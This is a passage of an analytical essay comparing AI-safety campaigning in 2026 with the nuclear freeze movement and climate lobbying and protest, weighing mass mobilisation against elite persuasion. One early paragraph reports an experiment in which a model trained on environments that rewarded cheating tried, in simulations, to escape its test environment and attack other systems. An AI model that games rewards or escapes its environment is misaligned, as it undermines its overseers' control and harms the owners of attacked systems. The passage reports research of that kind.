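Much inside work is secret. A manager who argued in July for another week of checks left no public record, while the letter had hundreds of signatures, so outsiders will tend to give the letter credit that the manager deserves. The earlier staff revolts at OpenAI are easier to judge because they happened more openly.

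*Groups raise money from victories.* Donors would rather hear that a group won a pause than that it might have added two days to one. This can distort the record even if nobody lies, because groups that happened to campaign just before a pause will say so and the rest will say nothing. Companies are also tempted to credit their own prudence. A claim is more convincing if the group wrote down beforehand what it expected its campaign to change, and by when. Documents can also support a claim, as they did with California's SB 53.

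Anthropic suspects that its clean-up in the spring may have prevented worse incidents, but incidents that didn't happen can't be observed. To test the idea, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is much better evidence than a claim of success alone, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and a simulation can't show how many real attacks the clean-up prevented.

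### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful record would show when OpenAI decided to begin its two-week pause, but neither of its posts about the pause gives that date. Press reports from late July don't establish it either. Semafor reported that Altman said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved in the attack, while Axios reported that the attack had forced the company to pause "its own model training".

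Training schedules from before and after 28 July would show whether the letter changed the length of the pause. If executives had planned to resume in early August and postponed after hearing from signatories, the letter would deserve a lot of credit. It would deserve very little if the list of technical conditions for restarting existed before the letter circulated and OpenAI restarted as soon as it met them. Minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which received regular briefings on the new controls, could show who asked for what. Messages to and from the White House would help establish what role officials played, and drafts of the public posts might show whether anyone removed a mention of the letter.

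The evaluators now inside OpenAI probably have too little access to find most of this. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is more promising, because discovery could produce the messages and testimony from the people who wrote them. But the state has to prove that OpenAI was reckless before the attack, so its lawyers may have little reason to ask why the company was careful afterwards.

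## The nuclear freeze of the 1980s and the 2026 call to freeze AI

OpenAI and Anthropic ended their training pauses in 2026 when they decided they were ready. Some campaigners want a halt that the companies can't lift on their own, and in October 2026 they held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Their model was the nuclear freeze, an American movement of the early 1980s that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Historians still argue about what that movement achieved, and their answers matter to anyone choosing between *mass mobilisation* (organising large numbers of ordinary people to act on a demand) and *elite persuasion* (convincing the few people with the power to decide).

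### What scientists won by lobbying

The campaign against nuclear weapons began with elite persuasion. In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb privately urged the American government not to use it on Japan without warning, but the government did so anyway. The scientists had more success that autumn against a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. They formed a federation, explained physics to senators, and spoke to newspapers and civic groups. In August 1946 President Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. But many of the scientists cared more about international control of the bomb, and that effort failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept the other's terms.

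From 1957, the Pugwash conferences let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk in private. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismometers that could detect underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more, and the talks on a complete test ban stalled.

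The treaty of 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, so it didn't depend on the Pugwash proposal, though years of such contacts had probably made agreement easier. It did address the public's fear of fallout. An American test in 1954 had showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and by the early 1960s parents knew that radioactive strontium was collecting in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders another reason to reach an agreement. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded an anti-testing group, used both inside and outside strategies. He carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, then helped run the public campaign for Senate approval of the treaty.

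The two countries then moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more of them after 1963 than before. With the fallout mostly gone, the public lost interest. This is an awkward precedent for AI campaigners because it suggests that people alarmed by a side effect may be satisfied once it is gone.

### A demand anyone could understand

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. She wanted both superpowers to ban all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and the systems that deliver them. According to *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), she thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these relied on technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. A freeze took one sentence to explain and would bind the Soviets too.

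Activists tested the idea locally in 1980, when Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and others put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Lovely describes a coalition that included retired admirals, labour unions, people who wanted a balanced budget, and the Catholic bishops, whom the historian Henry Maar calls its "moral backbone".

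Congress gave the movement much less than the voters had. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Opponents had added an amendment that would cancel the freeze if arms cuts didn't follow within a set time. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new missile that could carry up to ten warheads and that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the freeze aside that October. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Polls had found large majorities for a freeze, so millions of its supporters must have voted for Reagan. The campaign shrank quickly after that and merged with an older peace group in 1987.

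### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

The movement didn't get a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons, and the world's stock of warheads grew until 1986. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the 2026 protest, claims that after the Central Park rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The dates don't fit this well. In November 1983 NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on them. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't sign the treaty that eliminated such missiles until December 1987, five and a half years after the rally.

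Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, makes a more careful case in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation. In April 1982 Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. In May he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. The June rally came too late to explain that proposal, but the movement was already strong by the spring. White House records show that officials organised a publicity effort against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, said they had feared it would lose them votes in Congress for new weapons.

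This evidence shows that the administration took the movement seriously, but it doesn't show that the movement changed what Reagan wanted. The historian Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had long hoped to abolish nuclear weapons. Proposing cuts was also a good way to defeat the freeze, since he could say he was offering something better than a halt. The movement's influence is easier to see in Congress, where moderate Democrats such as Les Aspin and Al Gore used public pressure to win a more flexible American position in the talks. In return, they voted for the MX, a missile that the movement opposed.

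Others credit Reagan's military build-up, and Soviet records partly support them. Gorbachev warned colleagues before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another arms race, according to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. But earlier Soviet leaders had responded to the same build-up by leaving the talks, so it can't be the whole explanation either.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to scientists. Soviet physicists who knew their Western colleagues through Pugwash and similar meetings had access to Gorbachev. They encouraged him to stop nuclear testing, which he did from August 1985 until early 1987, although Reagan refused to join him. In 1986 they helped American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Evangelista thinks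 it was hard to get outside ideas into the Soviet system, but that they could change policy quickly once they reached the top. Far fewer people could get a decision in the United States, although many more could get a hearing.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. In November 1981, weeks after huge protests in West Germany, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Many people assumed that Moscow would never agree. When Gorbachev accepted something close to it years later, Reagan could hardly reject his own idea. On this reading, protest helped by getting a leader to make a public offer, but the offer led to an agreement only after the other side changed leaders. The marchers who ask AI chief executives to promise a conditional pause are trying something similar.

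### The walkout of October 2026

Irreplaceable, the main organiser of the AI walkout, launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable lists 22 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race, which had organised the San Francisco marches.

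WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reported that the walkout's organisers demanded a pause on new AI development until the public has more say over the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. Irreplaceable shortens these demands to "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Its *Our Plan* aims to agree a federal agenda with the group's allies in 2027, press every candidate to endorse it in 2028, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

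On 20 October activists rallied in about 50 cities and campuses. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* had reported plans for walkouts at more than 100 colleges, so the protest was probably smaller than the organisers had hoped. Nobody appears to have published a national headcount. The table draws on KQED, WTXL, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* and Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

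| Place | Who took part | What they stressed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About two dozen protesters | Unelected technology companies; water for data centres |
| Florida A&M University | Students with the group Dream Defenders | Surveillance; AI that rejects job applicants |
| Colorado School of Mines, Golden | Students | Cheating; climate; fewer coding jobs |
| Public Utilities Commission, Denver | A public rally | A statewide moratorium and limits on data centres |
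| State House, Boston | Students and the state teachers' union | Public oversight; "educators, not ed-tech" |

Every freeze ballot of the early 1980s contained roughly the same proposal. The marchers of 2026 shared a slogan but made different demands. A state could meet the Denver demand without affecting how anyone trains a model in California.

Critics mostly attacked the walkout's funding. Protos reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week, had disclosed no donors, and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047. Nine days after the walkout, Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, had already argued that industry insiders and political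 groups were spreading such accusations, though he accepted that many well-funded groups were promoting warnings about AI. The complaint about paying organisers is weak, because movements often do so. The complaint about secret donors is fairer, especially because Irreplaceable campaigns against the power of hidden money.

The nuclear freeze survived a worse accusation in the autumn of 1982, when Reagan suggested that Soviet agents were behind it. The FBI reported the following March that Moscow had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. By then the freeze had won nearly every statewide vote, and it was hard to believe in a foreign plot when the campaigners were people's neighbours and priests. Irreplaceable can't yet show similar local support, but it was less than two months old at the time of the walkout, while Kehler's first ballot came about a year and a half before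 the Central Park rally.

### The case for a mass movement

Public opinion already favours the campaigners. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement calling for human control of AI, 69% of respondents supported prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe, and 9% disagreed. The poll's sponsors chose the wording, but an independent NBC poll in the spring also found that more people viewed AI negatively (46%) than positively (26%), according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

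The campaigners' problem is that AI is not a top issue for voters. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites a finding by the pollster David Shor that AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a rapid rise in September. A movement could raise that ranking. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a group that organises protests against data centres, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. Access is also fragile without voter support, as became clear when the White House turned against the American testing centre.

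The freeze both supports and weakens this argument. It got a resolution through the House that no amount of expert briefing would have produced. But Mondale's defeat shows that a popular demand may do little for the candidate who adopts it. Getting a politician's attention also doesn't always take a mass movement. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, had a meeting planned with one member of Congress soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. About six members came, "frantically asking a bunch of questions", according to thezvi. Coxon's public resignation did more to get lawmakers' attention that week than any march, though they may have been so anxious partly because voters already were.

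### The case against

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that nobody could steer such a movement for long. Supporters commit to a specific demand and treat any change to it as betrayal, but the most useful AI rules change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be defending an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths and show that their goal is the same. There is no such count for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as jobs and the environment, to take over the movement.

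The walkout gives him some support, and so does a bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its profits and keep electricity prices down. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective". The article also describes people worried about catastrophe as "a very junior partner" in the coalition. They can be at odds with the other groups. Understanding AI reports that a programmer who fears AI could cause human extinction went to the London march in February and told readers that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb".

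The nuclear freeze is evidence against the strongest version of Leicht's claim. The movement kept the same demand for years and held together a coalition that included pacifists and admirals. Forsberg's wording helped, because a ban on *all* new nuclear weapons didn't go out of date when engineers designed another missile. A pause on all new AI development has the same advantage over a limit on computing power. The weak point of the AI pause is the condition for ending it, because legislators could claim that almost any law gives the public "a say". Leicht warns that they will answer a vague demand with a symbolic gesture. Many members of the House did something like that in May 1983, when they voted for the freeze and then for the MX missile.

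Leicht also worries that existing support could lose credibility. He thinks senators voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition was genuine, and that they would discount it if AI safety funders seemed to have manufactured it. The accusation he predicted came within a year. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (July 2026) attacked Humans First, which calls itself conservative, for taking a start-up loan from the Center for AI Safety, working with Green Party organisers and drawing small crowds. It is unclear whether legislators now discount public opinion, but November's ballot votes against data centres give them a good reason not to.

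The marches of the early 1980s didn't stop American scientists from working a few years later with Soviet physicists who had access to Gorbachev. But the scientists hadn't founded the movement, so they weren't obviously responsible for the marchers' mistakes. AI safety organisations that start or fund protest groups don't have that protection.

Leicht would rather see many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific interest, such as artists concerned about copyright. The campaign against AI in schools is a good example. New York City adopted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils. According to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026), Google said on election day that it would switch off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators turned them on, and parents' groups still rallied in seven cities just over a week later. The parents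 have a clear demand, and Google wants to keep their schools as customers. But a company could meet all their demands without slowing development of its most capable models.

The nuclear record favours using both inside and outside strategies, with some separation between them. Public pressure made politicians want an agreement, while people with access to them supplied terms that both governments could accept. The 1963 treaty shows the danger of basing those terms on whatever alarms the public most. AI experts would therefore do well to prepare a proposal that covers training itself and that an outsider could verify.

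### Where the comparison breaks down

Forsberg's proposed freeze applied to both superpowers. The Boston organisers called for a national one, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), and Irreplaceable's plan ends with federal rules. Critics could object that China would keep developing AI, a weakness Forsberg designed her proposal to avoid. Campaigners could fix this by asking for a freeze that starts when both countries can verify it. The companies say they want something similar, and some experts suggest a deal like a nuclear treaty, with verification and limits on both sides (both reported by Fortune in July). Verification would be harder for AI because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers, whereas an underground nuclear test shakes the ground for thousands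 of kilometres.

Governments also bought every nuclear weapon, so Congress could have stopped the MX missile by refusing to pay for it. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so to stop its development Congress would have to pass a law forbidding it, and the government would have to enforce that law against companies that can spend heavily on lawyers and elections.

Hundreds of millions of people also use those companies' chatbots, and a freeze would deny them better ones. Building warheads provided jobs, but consumers had no use for the warheads themselves. Campaigners can reply that under a freeze on new models, people could keep using the ones they have.

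After Hiroshima, people could easily picture the danger of nuclear weapons. AI has had no equivalent event, and the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists but left nothing to photograph. Data centres are visible, which may be why so many protesters talk about them.

The largest difference may be time. More than seven years passed between Forsberg's call and the 1987 treaty, which covered only a small share of the world's warheads. Irreplaceable aims for binding rules in a little over three years. Its walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten years, about a third of it would fall before the rules took effect. People who expect the danger sooner have more reason to focus on the few officials and executives who could act this year, even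 if a movement would get them a better deal later.

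## The climate movement's lobbyists and protesters

In 2009 America's largest environmental groups focused on the few people who could pass a climate law, but failed to get one passed. Protest then became a bigger part of the movement, and in 2022 Congress passed a climate law that relied on subsidies instead of limits on emissions. British campaigners had friendlier politicians to work with, at least until recently.

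### The cap-and-trade bill of 2009

Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In 2007 large companies and environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to get such a law through Congress. They hoped a market-based plan would attract Republicans, whose votes they needed because some Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose any cap. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In July 2010 the Senate majority leader gave up because no version could get close to the 60 votes needed to beat a filibuster.

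The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blamed USCAP's reliance on bargaining among insiders. Its members had written a detailed plan with industry but had few organised supporters outside Washington. She contrasted this with Barack Obama's health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had studied their defeat in 1994 and built a network that reached into states and towns. In August 2009, conservative Tea Party protesters shouted at Democrats in public meetings and attacked both bills. Climate campaigners had to hastily put together a publicity campaign in response.

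Many people who worked on the climate bill blame the recession or Obama instead. Skocpol replies that health reform passed during the same recession and that its campaigners made the same complaints about Obama. His staff helped find the last votes for the climate bill in the House, and his chief of staff told its supporters to "get me some Republicans". But the recession probably did some damage. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that online interest in global warming fell in states where unemployment rose.

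The filibuster is a bigger problem for Skocpol's comparison. Health reform passed the Senate with only Democratic and allied independent votes, so its campaigners only had to keep those senators united. Climate campaigners needed to win over Republicans or coal-state Democrats. Skocpol accepts that this made defeat likely, but thinks only pressure from voters in the senators' home states could have changed that. She may be right, though nobody knows whether a movement in Ohio or West Virginia would have been strong enough.

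Bill McKibben, a writer and protest organiser, raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that a partial reform helps in health care, but a small price on carbon might do too little to limit warming. AI campaigners have the same reason to ask whether a law that can pass would reduce the danger enough.

### From Keystone XL to the Inflation Reduction Act

In the summer of 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House. McKibben and others wanted Obama to block Keystone XL, a pipeline that would carry oil from Canada's tar sands. The pipeline was a good target because it crossed a border, so the president could refuse a permit without asking Congress. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had said the year before that her department was inclined to approve it. Obama delayed the decision, then refused the permit in 2015. Donald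 Trump revived the project, and Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. The administration's shift from Clinton's position is good evidence that protest mattered, although a fall in oil prices had made refusal easier by 2015.

The Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists, then pressed Democrats for a Green New Deal, a much larger public programme of clean energy and jobs. Its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018 to demand it. Biden didn't adopt the whole idea, but after winning the 2020 primaries he put Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash on a climate task force. That July he proposed spending $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over ten. Sunrise wasn't the only reason for the change. Biden also needed the left's votes, and the pandemic had made large spending plans more acceptable.

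Insiders decided what the Inflation Reduction Act would contain. Democrats used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, which favoured taxes and subsidies over new regulations. They still needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from coal-rich West Virginia. He rejected a programme that would have paid utilities to switch to clean power and penalised those that didn't, then negotiated the final text privately with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Their deal tied new wind leases on federal land and waters to further oil and gas leasing. The act passed in August 2022 without a Republican vote. Protest had helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but there is little sign that Sunrise's attacks on Manchin influenced him.

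Republicans cut much of the law in July 2025, without any Democratic votes. They ended the tax credits for electric cars and home improvements and began phasing out those for wind and solar power. Nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of their credits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). According to Legal Planet's *What We Know About Trump's Impact on Clean Energy* (2026), $115 billion of tax credits remained intact, and Congress had repealed or begun phasing out about five times as much. Some projects could still claim the credits that were ending.

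Sources disagree about what happened to the grants. Legal Planet says the government has cancelled about a third of $145 billion in clean energy spending. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) says the 2025 law rescinded the vast majority of the grant and loan programmes. The two sources may be counting different things, because Congress mostly took back money that agencies hadn't yet committed.

The effects on electricity look less severe. In her model, described in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New Analysis Shows That After the OBBBA...*, the power sector keeps 74% of the new clean capacity and 67% of the emissions cuts expected between 2025 and 2035 under Biden's policies. The model covers only electricity and omits some of Trump's other obstacles, such as permit freezes. It also assumes that Biden's law would have worked as planned, which Bermel doubts. Even so, clean power can now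 often compete on cost, so some of the transition no longer depends on Biden's law.

### Britain's net zero law

Britain began with much more agreement. Only three MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008 (Christie-Miller, 2025, *Repealing the Climate Change Act would be deeply un-Conservative*). Friends of the Earth had campaigned for such a law since 2005, and Bryony Worthington, who had worked there, helped draft the Act from inside government. It required emissions to fall 80% below 1990 levels by 2050 and created an independent Committee on Climate Change to advise ministers.

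Extinction Rebellion used mass civil disobedience to demand that Britain reach net zero by 2025, meaning that it would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. Jonathon Porritt, in *A Great Big Shout-Out to Extinction Rebellion!*, claimed that the group transformed British climate politics in 11 days. Judging by the dates, it played a smaller role in the law that followed than his claim suggests.

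| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Energy minister Claire Perry says she will seek advice on tighter targets |
| 8 October 2018 | The UN's climate panel reports on limiting warming to 1.5°C |
| 15 October 2018 | Perry asks the committee when Britain should reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches |
| 15–25 April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion blocks roads and bridges in London |
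| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| June 2019 | Theresa May's government puts the 2050 target into law |

The blockades can't have caused Perry's request, and the committee must have written most of its 277-page report before the blockades began. Business leaders had also called for net zero by 2050, according to Zemo's *Energy Minister asks CCC whether UK should have 'net zero' CO2 target* (2018).

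But the protests could have helped persuade ministers to accept the advice within weeks. *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions* (Evans 2018) reported that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had resisted Perry's first announcement, so they might have stalled again. May also had personal reasons to act. *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate*, by Jill Rutter, described her as "a prime minister in search of a legacy".

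Chris Skidmore, the minister who signed the target into law, told Carbon Brief that he had gathered Extinction Rebellion, Greenpeace and other groups and warned them that the target would probably never happen if they called it inadequate. He has an interest in making his meeting sound important, and Extinction Rebellion's *Statement on the Committee on Climate Change report* (2019) had already said that 2050 "condemns us to a bleak future". Still, his story suggests that the government wanted campaigners' approval, or at least their silence. The protests probably made it easier to decide quickly on a target that officials and scientists had proposed.

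Rutter objected that ministers were making a major economic decision with hardly any debate. Her complaint has looked more important since October 2025, when the Conservatives, whose own prime minister had adopted the target, promised to repeal the whole Climate Change Act.

### Insulate Britain and the new protest laws

In September 2021 Insulate Britain, an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion, began blocking motorways. The group's *We're facing tyranny and treason* lists its two demands: the government should pay to insulate all social housing by 2025, and produce a binding plan to refit every home by 2030. After three weeks, 72% of the public opposed the protests, according to a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch, a site critical of the group. In February 2022 Insulate Britain announced that it had failed (The Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022)).

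The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, disagrees. In *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation*, it points out that Labour adopted insulation as a priority that April and the government announced a £1 billion scheme in November. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab also credits the protests with raising the issue's profile and helping moderate groups gain traction.

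Energy prices are a more convincing explanation for the money. The London Economic reported early in 2022 that millions of households were about to pay £693 more a year for energy, and that businesses were calling for insulation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed prices up further. The protests may have helped persuade the government to choose insulation over other ways to cut bills, but £1 billion is only about £36 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million homes, far less than the group had asked for.

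The protests had a clearer effect on protest law. The government introduced its Police Bill in March 2021, six months before the first roadblock, so Insulate Britain didn't cause it. But that November, ministers added new offences aimed at people who block major roads or attach themselves to things. The House of Lords rejected these, and the government brought most of them back in the Public Order Act of 2023. In The Eco Experts' *Half of Brits disagree with the protest tactics of Insulate Britain*, activists said that a court had barred them from explaining their motives to juries, though some juries acquitted them anyway.

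In July 2024 a judge gave five activists from Just Stop Oil, a related group, sentences of four to five years for planning to disrupt the M25. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group's campaign hadn't turned the public against net zero policies. The campaign had made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, but its effect on state repression was ambiguous.

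Disruption also got a small group a lot of attention. An Extinction Rebellion march in April 2023 drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil got more newspaper coverage that month. Much of that coverage was about disruption and crime. A few spectacular stunts can attract headlines, but *The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz, Shreedhar and colleagues, 2024) found that British newspapers generally gave legal climate actions more coverage than illegal ones and treated them more favourably.

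### A target set by a court

Dutch campaigners got a faster cut in emissions by suing their government. The environmental foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens brought the case, and in 2015 judges ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on human rights law.

The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam early, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level. Pandemic lockdowns helped, and the country might have missed the target without them. The judges could set a numerical target because the government had already accepted that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40%. Courts have no comparable figure for a safe amount of AI development.

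### How climate became a party issue

In 1997 roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap to blame on industry, politicians or environmentalists.

Oil companies spread doubt about climate change. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted warming accurately for decades while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell reported that groups with funding from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were more likely to produce polarising material on the subject. Neither study measured how many voters changed their minds as a result.

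Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins found in 2012 that American concern about climate change had risen and fallen mainly with signals from politicians and the state of the economy. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that Republican voters' scepticism followed news coverage of Democratic politicians more closely than coverage of Republican ones. Republican voters may therefore have been reacting against the Democrats who delivered the warnings. Skocpol puts more weight on conservative donors and Tea Party activists, who made it politically risky for Republican politicians to compromise.

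How campaigners present solutions can matter too. In an experiment Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, 55% of Republicans accepted a statement about future warming when it came with a free-market solution, compared with 22% when the solution was government regulation. But every Republican senator refused to support cap and trade, even though it was a market-based policy.

Britain's experience is also evidence that activists did not cause most of the division. Its protests were at least as disruptive, yet the main parties kept similar long-term targets for years. Smith School's *Conservatives’ plan to scrap net zero target* explains that the Conservative leader David Cameron had adopted green policies to modernise his party. Voters in both countries seem to have been influenced partly by politicians they trusted.

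Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid this kind of polarisation "at all costs". Voters in both American parties still share many worries about AI, but the climate evidence suggests that careful wording won't be enough to keep it that way. Campaigners also need Republican politicians who will defend AI safety when doing so becomes inconvenient.

### What carries over to AI

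Anyone negotiating a federal AI law with friendly companies risks repeating the cap-and-trade defeat. The FRONTIER Act will also need 60 Senate votes, and Anthropic's approval isn't enough to get them. Its supporters should find out which Republican senators might vote for it and build support in those senators' states before the final bargaining. A law passed with only one party's votes can still do good, but the other party may repeal much of it three years later.

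Britain's experience suggests creating an official route for expert advice before a crisis. Because Parliament had already set up the Committee on Climate Change, the government could quickly turn public alarm into a specific target backed by a published plan. The AI Security Institute tests models, but no law requires ministers to ask for its advice on how fast companies should develop them, or to respond to that advice.

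Climate campaigners also had much better measurements. Scientists have tracked carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and a government can check its emissions against a target every year. There is no comparable measure of the chance of losing control of a future AI system.

Emissions come from billions of people and millions of businesses, whereas a few companies train the most capable AI models. This makes an AI law easier to apply, but gives each company more reason to fight the law and more influence over its wording. Cheap solar panels and batteries let governments cut emissions without asking people to use less electricity, but people who want to stop the development of more capable AI models have no equally capable safe substitute to offer.

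De Simone also cites Exxon as a reason not to let AI companies set the narrative. That is sensible advice about the companies' lobbying, but the comparison is weaker for public warnings. Exxon publicly played down a danger its scientists understood, while Dario Amodei and Sam Altman say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Oil companies employed climate scientists, but had nothing like the AI companies' safety teams. AI campaigners therefore have possible allies inside the companies, which climate campaigners never had, and they have more to lose if the companies stop listening to them.

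## What studies of many campaigns find

Someone who wants to show that protest works can cite Keystone XL, and someone who prefers lobbying can cite the private talks that settled the 2022 climate law. Researchers can avoid picking cases that suit a conclusion by studying a wide sample of campaigns, including failures, or by comparing places where chance affected how many people protested. The results are less favorable than lobbyists' and protesters' own accounts.

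### Most lobbying changes nothing

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a sample of American lobbying that included obscure issues. They picked organisations from the official lobbying register, favouring the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 federal issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years.

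In the finished book, Baumgartner and colleagues reported that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was defending the policy already in place. AI companies have this advantage when they oppose a new safety law, but not when they seek a change themselves by asking Congress to block state laws. That may be one reason Congress hasn't yet done so.

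About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. Lobbying in Washington therefore often means working with officials who already agree with you, which supports using "inside" and "outside" to describe what people do rather than who they are.

The sample probably undercounts court cases and agency rules, and it is more than twenty years old. It also can't show how money shaped the laws that existed before 1999. An industry that had won a favourable law in 1980 would appear in the study as a defender that needed to spend very little.

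### When going public helps

Success rates for inside and outside tactics are hard to compare because different groups choose them. Groups that campaign publicly might lose more often, for example, just because they take on harder issues. *Gaining access or going public* (Dür and Mateo, 2013) surveyed associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. Business associations tended to favour inside tactics and citizen groups public campaigns, though the gap depended on a group's resources and the kind of issue. The survey relied on groups' own accounts and examined which tactics they chose, not how well those tactics worked.

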